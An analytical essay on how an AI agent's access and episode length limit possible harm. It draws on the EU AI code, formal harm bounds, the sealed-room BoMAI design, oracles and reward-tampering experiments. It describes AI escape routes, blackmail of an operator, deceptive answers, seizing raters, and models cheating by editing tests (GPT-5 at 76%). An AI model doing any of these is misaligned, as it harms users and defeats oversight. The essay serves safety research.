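The European Union's guidance for AI companies covers affordances. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts prepared it, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. One chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm.

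The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the English *Safety & Security Chapter* lists possible sources of systemic risk under separate headings for capabilities, propensities, and "model affordances and other systemic risk sources." The first entry under the third heading is access to tools, computational power or physical systems, including critical infrastructure. This heading is much broader than affordances in Gibson's or Apollo's sense, since it also includes the number of users, weak security and a lack of transparency. Credentials, money and network connections don't appear by name.

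The length of an episode doesn't appear either, although the list of capabilities includes long-horizon planning. The drafters call their lists non-exhaustive, so this omission is weak evidence about how much they think duration matters. Some of the features they think can contribute to a systemic risk are more telling. The harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond, it may be difficult or impossible to reverse, and a small number of events may be enough to trigger it. A short episode could cause harm with all of these features.

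Companies that sign the code commit to evaluating their models' affordances and describing them in a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. They must update the report if the affordances change materially, for example because the model gets more tools or more computing power to run on. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Sharkey and colleagues similarly recommended in 2023 that any proposal to expand a system's affordances should go through an audit.

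The code still relies mainly on capabilities for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It has companies define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and lets them add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. A company may therefore consider affordances at this stage but doesn't have to base its tiers on them.

The code's obligations also fall on the company that provides the model, but a customer often decides what an agent can access. Providers are supposed to consider the software and computing resources they can reasonably foresee customers combining with their models. A provider can foresee that some customers will connect agents to their bank accounts, but it is much less likely to know that one of them has set no spending limit.

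## How access and number of actions combine: a simple model

Access and the number of actions both limit what an agent can do in an episode. A small mathematical model can show how the two interact, because it lets one change while the other stays fixed. The model is a *decision process*, a standard description of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. At first, it ignores whether an agent would want to do harm and covers only the harm it could do.

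### Building the model

The model has four ingredients:

- A *state*, $s$, describes the whole situation, including the contents of files and accounts, any harm already done, and anything the agent has picked up so far, such as a password.
- The agent's access, $A$, determines which actions it can take in each state. It can always do nothing.
- Each action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$ with some probability, $P(s' \mid s, a)$.
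- The harm, $D(s)$, is the total damage to expect if the agent does nothing from state $s$ onward, whether that damage has already happened or will happen years later. In the starting state it is zero.

This definition of harm includes effects that outlast the episode. If an agent schedules a fraudulent payment for next month and its episode ends a second later, the payment counts in full.

$H(T, A)$ is then the greatest expected harm that any policy can cause in $T$ actions with access $A$, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. One can calculate it by working backward from the end of the episode. With no actions left, $H_0(s) = D(s)$. With $t+1$ actions left, the most harmful choice is the action with the highest average over the states it could lead to:

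$$H_{t+1}(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, H_t(s')$$

Repeating this step $T$ times and taking the value for the starting state gives $H(T, A)$.

Researchers who check automated systems for safety use a similar quantity. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the probability of reaching a set of target states within $k$ steps, and the maximum of that probability over all policies or a chosen subset of them. $H$ uses expected damage instead of a probability because losing $5 million is worse than losing $500, even though both are bad outcomes.

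$H$ never falls as $T$ grows, because an agent with 41 actions can follow its most harmful 40-action policy and then do nothing, which leaves the expected harm unchanged. $H$ also never falls as $A$ grows, provided that the new access only adds options, because every policy the agent could follow before is still available. Both results assume that nothing else changes. If a company gives an agent more access but also watches it more closely, the risk could go down.

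### Two limiting cases

If every outcome the agent can reach under $A$ is harmless, then $H(T, A) = 0$ for every $T$, even if the agent runs for a year. The same idea appears in *PrIC3* (2020), which presents a method for proving that a system's chance of reaching a bad state stays below some threshold. When the threshold is zero, the exact probabilities no longer matter, only whether the system can reach a bad state at all. The next section discusses sealing an agent in a room, which is one way to try to make every reachable outcome harmless.

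If a single permitted action can cause a loss $L$, then $H(1, A) \geq L$. Since $H$ never falls as $T$ grows, it is at least $L$ for longer episodes too. If the action works only with probability $p$, the lower bound is $pL$.

Restricting access can therefore bring $H$ to zero however long the episode is, but no limit on length above zero actions can do so for every kind of access. This doesn't prove that access matters more in ordinary cases, because hardly any useful agent has access so narrow that every outcome it can reach is harmless, and few companies would knowingly let a new agent destroy something valuable with one command.

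For the cases in between, there is a simple upper bound:

$$H(T, A) \leq \min(T \cdot m,\; M)$$

Here $m$ is the most expected harm that one action can add in any state the agent can reach, and $M$ is the harm in the worst outcome it can reach in any number of actions. Both numbers depend on access. A limit on the number of actions gives a useful guarantee when $M$ is much larger than $m$, because the agent needs at least $M/m$ actions to cause the worst outcome.

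The bound doesn't help when the harm needs a lot of preparation. Suppose the last of the sixty actions in the earlier payroll example does all the damage. Then $m$ equals $M$, although $H$ is zero until the sixtieth action. Arguments for short episodes depend on takeover following this pattern, and where it does, a limit of forty actions removes the danger. However, the figure of sixty is for an agent that starts without the payroll password, and an agent that has the password might need only two.

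### Payments, a database and a lost credential

Suppose an agent can make one payment of up to $500 each minute, and the company never recovers any of the money. The agent can lose $30,000 in an hour and $720,000 in a day. Halving either the length of the episode or the maximum payment halves the possible loss, so duration matters as much as access. If the company also sets a total limit of $2,000, the agent can reach it in four minutes and lose nothing more in the rest of the hour, so access then matters more than duration.

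In the second example, the harm depends on the agent's access and not on the length of the episode. An agent has permission to delete a database that is worth $5 million to its owner, who has no backup. Deleting it takes one command, so $H$ is $5 million whether the episode has one action or a thousand. The owner could reduce $H$ by making a backup or giving the agent a read-only credential, but not by shortening the episode.

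Duration does best in the third example. The agent starts without permission to delete the database, but somebody may have left the credential in a file or a log. Each action searches one place, has a 0.1% chance of finding the credential, and if it does, deletes the database immediately. If the chances are independent, the greatest expected loss is

$$H(T, A) = \$5{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.999^T)$$

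This comes to about $50,000 after 10 actions and $3.16 million after 1,000. With the same starting access, the expected loss is more than sixty times as large in the longer episode. If there is no credential to find, the expected loss is zero however long the episode runs.

| The agent's access | 1 action | 10 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 payments, no total limit | $500 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
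| $500 payments, $2,000 total limit | $500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Permission to delete the database | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 0.1% chance per action of finding the credential | $5,000 | about $50,000 | about $3.16 million |
| No credential to find | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The independence assumption matters more in long episodes than in short ones. If the credential is certainly in one of 1,000 files and the agent never opens the same file twice, the expected loss is again $50,000 after 10 actions, but the full $5 million after 1,000.

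Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use the same formula for the chance that an agent takes at least one harmful action in an episode. Both are economists or analysts in the Federal Reserve System, and they adapt a method that banks use for loans. They multiply that chance by the severity of the harm and by the *blast radius*, meaning the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach:

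$$\text{expected harm} \approx \left[1 - (1-h)^T\right] \times \text{severity} \times \text{blast radius}$$

The number of actions appears only in the first factor, and doubling it can at most double the result. Access determines the blast radius and, as the credential example shows, often also affects $h$, the chance of harm per action. One new credential could multiply the blast radius by a thousand.

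Nagaraj and Lee warn against estimating the factors separately and multiplying their averages. An outsider who hijacks an agent may make harmful actions more likely, hide the evidence and widen the agent's privileges at once. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the figure shows the direction of the error but not its usual size.

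### Empowerment and the number of reachable outcomes

These calculations require someone to put a price on every outcome. *Empowerment*, an older measure of an agent's influence, avoids this and still depends on both access and the number of actions. It comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, who wanted a general-purpose goal for artificial agents and took inspiration from animals, people and board games. They treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends through the world to its own sensors. Its $n$-step empowerment is the greatest amount of information that $n$ actions can send to the sensor reading that follows them:

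$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(a_1, \dots, a_n;\, o_n)$$

Here $o_n$ is the sensor reading, $I$ is the average number of bits it reveals about the actions, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions in advance. When actions have no random effects, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013).

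On an endless grid, an agent that can move one square in any of four directions or stay put can reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Its five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could see and push, the figure rose to as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 221 outcomes. The agent had the same five actions and five steps, but it could affect more of its surroundings.

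They also put the agent in a walled maze of 100 squares. In ten steps from the worst-placed square, it could reach only about half as many squares as in five steps from the best-placed one. Its empowerment in the maze can never exceed $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, while on the open grid it keeps growing with the number of steps. The walls limit the agent in much the same way as the $2,000 total limit in the payments example.

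Empowerment is still a poor measure of harm, because it counts outcomes without considering what they are worth. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can do one of two things for a person. It can give her a board of seven switches that serve none of her goals, or it can let her achieve any of four goals she might have. A robot that maximized her empowerment would give her the board, which offers $3 \log_2 8 = 9$ bits over three steps, while the useful help offers only $\log_2 13$, or about 3.7 bits.

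Empowerment also ignores how harmful the outcomes are. An agent that controls seven harmless indicator lights for three steps has 9 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can only delete the $5 million database or leave it alone has one bit. Klyubin and colleagues ignored the meaning of outcomes on purpose because they wanted a measure that would work for any task, but this is a reason not to use empowerment as a risk score.

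It could also mislead people about the importance of duration. For a version of empowerment that counts the whole sequence of states, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an upper limit of $T \log_2 k$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $k$ is the number of actions available at each step. Doubling the number of steps doubles this limit, but doubling the number of available actions adds only one bit per step. Anyone who read the formula as a measure of danger would conclude that duration matters far more than access, but only because the formula counts all actions equally, whether they delete data or switch on a light.

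Empowerment also differs from $H$ in counting only effects that the agent can sense. When the agent on the grid could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was the same as if there were no box, whereas $H$ would count any damage the box did, even after the episode. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) also points out that empowerment can go up and down forever depending on whether the number of steps is even or odd. $H$ can't do this, because an agent can always stop once it has done the most harm it can.

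### Permissions that are harmful only in combination

If the harm from several permissions were just the sum of the harms from each, a company could review them one at a time. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a simple case where that fails. An agent that may read confidential documents but not send anything can't leak them. Nor can an agent that may send email to outsiders but not read the documents. An agent with both permissions can leak everything without breaking a single rule. If leaks are the only harm of interest, then for every $T$,

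$$H(T, \{\text{read}\}) = H(T, \{\text{send}\}) = 0, \quad \text{but} \quad H(2, \{\text{read}, \text{send}\}) > 0$$

Limiting each episode to one action would prevent the leak, as long as the agent remembers nothing from earlier episodes, but it would also prevent almost any useful work.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) generalizes this. The paper represents a system by its capabilities and a list of rules under which certain capabilities together produce another. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the *closure*, which contains everything the system can eventually do. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The proof that two safe sets can make an unsafe one needs only three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and a forbidden $f$, and one rule, that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. Each of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is safe alone, but a system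 with both can reach $f$.

The closure has no time limit, so a safe set in Spera's sense corresponds to $H$ being zero for every $T$. Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, which matches the result that $H$ never falls as access grows. Removing a permission therefore never makes a safe agent unsafe, but adding a permission that was harmless in another agent might.

Duration matters here because capabilities can take several steps to combine. In Spera's illustration, a travel-booking system starts with two capabilities, understanding requests and looking up customer profiles, and has all twelve after five rounds of applying the rules. The last, a discounted package, becomes available only once three earlier ones are in place, so an episode that ends before then never reaches it.

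Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades, and the theorem is very simple. Spera also finds that 42.6% of 900 task records from two public collections contain at least one step that needs several capabilities at once. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure suggests that combinations are common but does not measure how often they are dangerous.

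Twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a person reviewing them can easily miss a harmful combination. A computer can check any given set quickly, but only if somebody has written down all the rules. Muruaga's proposed safeguard depends on a similar list. It records what an agent has done during a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. It also keeps running totals of things like irreversible effects, and these totals work like the $2,000 total limit.

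Muruaga tested the safeguard on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks. He inserted the harmful action directly, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have chosen it. The safeguard cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas of the test. It also made the agents less useful, lowering their scores by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings. Muruaga's guarantee covers only combinations on the list, so an attack that nobody anticipated could still succeed.

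Some permissions let an agent change who has access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's request to read it. In the model, $A$ is the access an agent starts with, and the state records any access it gains later, so $H$ includes harm that becomes possible through such approvals. Calculating $H$ for a real company may be impossible, however. Parisel cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that it is generally hard to determine whether a user can eventually acquire a given right, unless the system's rules are restricted.

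### Motive, skill and detection

$H$ is a worst case over all policies, including many that a particular agent would never follow. An on-episode reward seeker with permission to delete the database has an $H$ of $5 million. But if deleting the database earns no reward, the agent has no reason to delete it and may cause harm only by accident.

More time or access can make an agent safer once we account for its motive. Suppose an agent has five actions to make the date-bug test pass, which is too few to fix the code but enough to delete the customer records that make the test fail. With forty actions, it could earn the same reward by fixing the bug, and might prefer to if deletion risked a penalty. $H$ is at least as high for the longer episode, but the harm the agent actually does could be lower.

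$H$ also assumes perfect skill. A policy that goes straight to the right file counts even if no existing model would find it, so $H$ can greatly overstate what a weak agent will do in a short episode. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a model that is closer to actual behavior. At each attempt, an agent may finish its task, stop safely, go beyond its approved limits, or carry on. The chance that it goes beyond its limits is the product of two others:

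$$e_t = a_t \times b_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits, and $b_t$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in its environment. Motive and skill mostly affect $a_t$, while permissions and isolation mostly affect $b_t$. Halving either one halves the risk per action.

The other possible endings greatly reduce the expected loss in long episodes. Suppose the agent in the credential example has a 1.9% chance per action of finishing its task and stopping, in addition to its 0.1% chance of finding the credential. With a limit of 10 actions, Bouke's formula for constant chances gives an expected loss of about $46,000, close to the earlier $50,000. With a limit of 1,000, it gives $250,000 instead of $3.16 million, because the agent almost always finishes long before the limit. An agent determined to find the credential would not finish early, so $H$ uses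 the higher figure.

$H$ also omits detection unless the state includes it. If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching and stopping the agent at each step, a forty-step plan succeeds about 13% of the time, while a one-step plan succeeds 95% of the time. Monitoring therefore works best against the slow plans that short episodes also prevent, and worst when the agent's access lets it do the damage at once. Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but their proof assumes that no review can intercept the irreversible action. Requiring a person to approve every deletion would violate that assumption.

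Bouke also examined 22 published incidents in which agents acted or tried to act beyond their limits, and found that the environment had let the action take effect in 20 of them. This fits the view that access matters, but failed attempts are probably less likely to become public, so the proportion is hard to interpret. None of the 102 safety evaluations in the same study reported everything needed to estimate the chances in Bouke's model. For now, a developer doing the credential calculation for a real agent has to guess the 0.1% figure.

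## An episodic agent in a sealed room

A developer could avoid guessing at such figures by arranging an agent's surroundings so that nothing it does to the outside world can raise its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe such an arrangement and prove a theorem about it. Nobody could run their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. But it is the purest example of an on-episode reward seeker without outside access, and its design specifies exactly what it cares about and what it can reach.

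### The room and its door

The computer running BoMAI is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent displays a text of limited length on a screen. The operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door unlocks, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

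Cohen and colleagues mean the sealing literally. In their design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a cage around the outside to block radio waves. She types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They consider whether she could signal to someone outside by blocking neutrinos, but a person stops only about one every few years. They think a large company could afford to build this.

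Their argument that the agent has no use for outside power has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode.
2. Nothing it does can reach the outside world before the operator leaves, and the episode is over by then.
3. The operator has therefore already given every reward for that episode.
4. Power over the outside world can't help the agent get what it wants.

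A causal diagram in the paper makes the same point with arrows from causes to effects. The agent's actions can affect a reward by way of the outside world, but only along a path like this one, where $i$ is the number of the episode:

$$\text{action}_i \to \text{room}_i \to \text{outside world} \to \text{room}_{i+1} \to \text{reward}_{i+1}$$

A causal path runs from the agent's action through the outside world to a reward in a later episode, because the operator leaves with whatever she has learned and she or a colleague later comes back. The agent doesn't optimize for that reward, and no such path leads to a reward in the same episode. Farquhar and colleagues later used the same kind of reasoning about causal paths for MONA.

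None of the four steps depends on how long the episode lasts. Cohen and colleagues do add a time limit, but "just to ensure it does not last forever." Outside power would be useless to the agent in an episode of an hour or a month, as long as the door stayed shut until the last reward. The argument depends on the order of events, which the door enforces.

Some outcomes the agent can reach from the room are still harmful. The operator might do something terrible on the agent's advice after she leaves, and in the simple model $H$ includes damage that happens after the episode. The room removes the agent's reason to cause such damage, but not all of its ability. A room that nobody ever left would remove the ability too, but it would be pointless because, as Cohen remarks in the discussion under his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), the effects that escape the room are the only reason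 to run the system.

### Why the door is not enough

Suppose the agent in the room cared about its reward in all future episodes. It could persuade the operator to go home and start a program that would eventually give it control of its rewards. If she left early, the agent would lose the rest of its reward for the current episode, but the later gain could easily outweigh that loss. The path in the diagram would end at something the agent wants, and the door would only delay its plan. The argument therefore needs a limit on what the agent cares about as well as on what it can reach.

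BoMAI's algorithm supplies the boundary on caring directly. When the agent is choosing its own actions, it follows the policy with the highest expected total reward over the $m$ steps of the current episode,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_{(i,0)} + r_{(i,1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)}\right],$$

and later rewards do not appear in the sum. Nobody can write such a formula into a language model's motives. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes short-sighted training from short-sighted thinking, and a developer controls only the training. Paul Christiano, in *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, likewise describes it as an "apparently optimistic assumption" that a learner will treat each episode independently, although he adds that most existing algorithms fit the assumption or need only trivial changes.

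One commenter on Cohen's post doubted that anyone needs both boundaries, arguing that the box needn't be secure if the agent doesn't want to get out, and the agent needn't be safe if it can't get out. Replying to a different objection, Cohen wrote that the agent lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure." Cohen is right about an agent that seeks only reward within the episode. If the box isn't secure, outside power might raise the agent's reward before the episode ends, which gives the agent a reason to want that power even though its final goal hasn't changed.

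### What the theorem proves

The four steps are about what would actually help the agent, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs, which it has to learn. It starts with an enormous collection of *world-models*, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards from the agent's actions. At the start of each episode, it selects the world-model that is most probable given everything it has observed, and plans with it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, but this happens less often as the agent has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

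A world-model can predict everything the agent sees and still give it a reason to interfere with the outside world. The operator has entered all the rewards by the time the door opens, but they are stored in the computer's memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) call this memory "a famously mutable substrate" in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. The agent might suspect that its real reward is whatever number the memory ends up holding. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process, after she leaves, that changes the number. This would undermine the third step, because the agent would not yet regard the rewards as final.

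If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the suspicion fits the agent's past experience as well as the truth does. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, conclude more generally that when an idealized agent learns its goal from a signal, no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is the signal itself. Developers can therefore decide when an episode ends, but that doesn't determine when the agent will consider its reward safe. The same problem arises for Carlsmith's model whose goal is that a number in a database never changes.

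Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by making the agent initially favor world-models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Each world-model has $\ell$ cells of memory for making predictions within an episode and unlimited memory for catching up between episodes. Other things being equal, its initial probability is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a world-model that needs 20 extra cells starts out $10^{20}$ times less probable.

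They call a world-model *benign* if the current episode's rewards don't depend on anything outside that the agent's current actions have affected. A model that isn't benign has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, which presumably takes more memory. The *space-requirements assumption* is that this is always so: any sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory within an episode than a perfectly accurate one does. With that assumption, they prove that

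$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode on, the agent uses only benign world-models}) = 1.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the agent's chosen world-models eventually become very accurate. By the assumption, any accurate model that isn't benign must use more memory than the true model. A small enough $\beta$ makes it very unlikely that the agent will keep choosing such models, which leaves only benign ones. For example, if the true model starts with an advantage of more than a million to one over all the models that use more memory combined, the chance that they keep overtaking it forever is below one in a million.

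The theorem is asymptotic, so it guarantees that a safe period eventually begins but sets no limit on how long that takes. For the time before that, Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument, which they call "hand-waving." They expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, especially since the mentor can demonstrate what opening the door does, but it isn't part of the proof.

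The evidence for the space-requirements assumption is also thin. Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard, using the smallest neural network that did better than the median on each. Larger environments generally needed wider networks. The network for one two-dimensional environment was 20 units wide, while those for two 24-dimensional environments were 400 and 1,600 wide, a fourfold difference that shows how rough the comparison is. The researchers don't claim to settle the matter and would like to compare environments where one completely contains the other.

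### Deceiving the operator

Even an agent with a benign world-model may deceive the operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize mistakes. They don't regard this as dangerous, because people could discover the error and try again. For example, a team could go back into the room and ask for the best argument against the agent's previous proposal, becoming better judges each time. The 2021 sequel also suggests sealing two debating agents in the room with the operator and making both lose if the door opens early.

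In the discussion under Cohen's post, Wei Dai gave an example where the deception seems dangerous, at least to the operator. Suppose she describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the agent has a reason to say no, because if she leaves, it loses the remaining rewards. A single message is enough to cause the harm, and the agent's incentive comes from the same rule that makes it uninterested in the outside world.

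Wei Dai also worried that the agent might earn high rewards by teaching the operator bad but very persuasive ideas, which she could then spread outside. Cohen replied that surprising outcomes such as human extinction are unlikely when nothing is aiming for them. That is a reasonable answer about extinction but less reassuring about ordinary accidents. For example, a cancer researcher might believe the agent's faulty proposal and harm patients while testing it, even though the agent gains nothing from their injuries.

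Duration matters more here than in the four-step argument. Wei Dai thought that if the agent could send enough messages, and long enough ones, some manipulation of this kind was more than 90% likely to be its best strategy. He suggested limiting both the number and the length of messages. If persuasion takes many messages, a short episode could prevent it, but it would not help with the medical example.

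Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail more serious than ordinary deception. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They doubt it could make the threat credible, because it can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after she leaves the room.

### One minute of internet access

Suppose the developers plug an internet cable into BoMAI's computer for one minute in the middle of an hour-long episode and change nothing else. The agent still cares only about its reward in this episode, but it can now affect the outside world before the operator leaves, so the second step fails. The third step depended on the second. Because the agent can act outside while some of its rewards are still to come, it no longer follows that outside power is useless to it.

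The agent could, for example, use the minute to make blackmail credible. It might find the operator's medical records and program a rented server to publish them the next day unless someone enters a password. After the developers unplugged the cable, it could offer the operator the password in return for the maximum reward. She could no longer prevent the damage by doing nothing. If she refused, the server would publish the records long after the episode ended, which would make no difference to the agent.

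Whether a particular agent could do this in a minute depends on its skill and on what the computers at the other end would accept. Removing the cable before the episode began would fix the argument, but shortening the episode would only give the agent less time to negotiate.

Letting the operator work outside the room would be like adding a cable. In some informal experiments, one person plays an AI in a box and tries to talk another person into letting it out. Cohen points out that an AI in this position isn't really boxed, because its words go straight to someone outside. Many software sandboxes also let an AI's words reach people outside.

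### An oracle with a short list of answers

An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and knows an answer that would get people to release it. They propose two ways to make it safe.

The first, the *counterfactual oracle*, works somewhat like the sealed room. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from people, and an automatic process sets the reward by comparing the answer with what really happens. The oracle can't gain by manipulating its readers, because it gets no reward when people read its answer. The answers can therefore be as long as people like.

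The second, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, relies on limited access. It can only choose from a list of answers that its developers believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no." A choice among $N$ answers carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 32 answers carries at most five. If developers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can allow every shorter message.

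Unlike BoMAI, the low-bandwidth oracle can have an episode that continues after its answer has reached the outside world. In one example, it names the company on a list of $N$ whose shares will do best over the following week. People act on the prediction, and a week later the oracle's reward is

$$R = \frac{N - r}{N - 1},$$

where $r$ is the company's actual rank, so the best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle has a reason to influence the market, for instance by naming a company whose shares will rise because investors trust the prediction. The episode lasts a week, but the list gives the oracle only $N$ ways to use it.

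Even with the list, the developers still need to limit what the oracle cares about. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it crucial that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. If each supplies five bits of a ten-bit answer, checking the 32 answers on each list doesn't establish that all 1,024 combinations are safe. The developers can avoid this if they can check and reward the first oracle's answer before running the second.

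Counting bits is a sensible precaution when the danger is what a message could persuade people to do, since a manipulative argument probably needs more than five bits. But like empowerment, it doesn't measure what the outcomes are worth, so it doesn't help if someone has connected an answer directly to something dangerous. If "yes" deletes the $5 million database, one bit is enough. Adding a thirty-third answer to a list of 32 harmless ones increases the information by only 0.04 bits, but if that answer deletes the database, it increases $H$ from zero to $5 million.

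## Which access gives a reward seeker a reason to do harm

An on-episode reward seeker has no reason to do most of the things its access would let it do. It might have the password to the payroll system, but it gains nothing from changing a salary unless that raises its reward before the episode ends. Access to the reward process matters most, because an agent that controls that process can raise its reward directly.

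Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, state this as a small theorem. Rewards run from 0 to 1. At each step, honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1, while a tampering action that is always available earns 1. If $Q$ is the total discounted reward from now on, assuming the agent does as well as it can afterwards, then

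$$Q(\text{tamper}) - Q(\text{honest}) \geq 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

An honest step gives up at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ now, and the agent can't make up the loss later, because an agent that keeps tampering already gets the maximum reward at every later step. This holds even if the discount factor is 0 and the agent values only its next reward. Shortening the agent's horizon therefore doesn't remove the incentive to tamper when tampering takes a single action. The theorem assumes that tampering always works. If the agent had a 10% chance of being caught immediately and getting nothing, the expected reward from tampering would be 0.9 for that step, and honest work with a reward of 0.95 would be better.

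Africa and Ting also trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. When the model still graded itself but the reward came from an outside measure, its grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when its grades set the reward. The two conditions differed only in whether the model controlled its reward. Writing down a high number is a very easy way to tamper, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about what larger agents would do in harder cases.

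### Real and simulated raters

Human raters can also be part of the reward process. In a comment challenging Carlsmith's report, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that an AI trained on human ratings could behave much like a schemer without any goals beyond the episode, as long as it understood its situation.

In his example, part of the training happens in a simulation, where the AI could seize the simulated raters and put them in suits that can only give a thumbs up. The AI knows that real people are watching and that only their ratings count. They would rate the seizure badly, so it leaves the simulated raters alone, and training reinforces the reasoning behind that choice. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead the AI to seize the real raters, because doing so would make the real ratings excellent.

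The AI in this example always wants high ratings on the current episode, and only its access to the people who give them changes. It never needs to lie or plan for deployment. If Wentworth is right, good behavior in a sealed test is poor evidence of how an agent will behave when it can reach its real raters. However, training would also reinforce a simpler lesson, that seizing raters is wrong. Both lessons fit the AI's behavior in training, and the argument doesn't establish which one it would learn.

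Carlsmith agreed that the chance to seize the reward process will sometimes give such an agent a reason to fake good behavior within the episode, but he was reassured that a short episode may not leave enough time for a seizure. His argument is fairly persuasive when the raters are human, since an agent would have to find them, overpower them and prevent a rescue before the ratings were due. It is weaker for coding tasks, where the rater is usually a file of tests, because an agent that can edit the file may need only one command to make any code pass.

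### Experiments on access to the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn that a reward seeker may eventually try to seize the reward process directly, citing *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues (2024). Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly given models a chance to exploit their tests or graders and counted how often the models did so. Only some of these experiments vary the model's access, and fewer vary the length of the task.

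*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions had to fail, so every pass was cheating. On realistic tasks involving several files, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when the researchers changed one expected answer, and 54% of the time when they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The models could read and edit the tests, although they had instructions not to change them.

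Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. Making them read-only had a smaller effect, because a model could still write code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer. The result for hidden tests follows partly from the design, since a model could pass a contradictory test it had never seen only by luck. It therefore shows that the models needed access to the tests to cheat successfully, but not that hiding the tests made them less inclined to cheat. Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failures, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, a much smaller change than hiding the tests produced.

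On a simpler set of tasks, instructing GPT-5 to stop and report any flawed test cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. A pure reward seeker would obey such an instruction only if it expected a reward for doing so, so either GPT-5 has other motives too, or it took the instruction as a clue to what the grader would reward.

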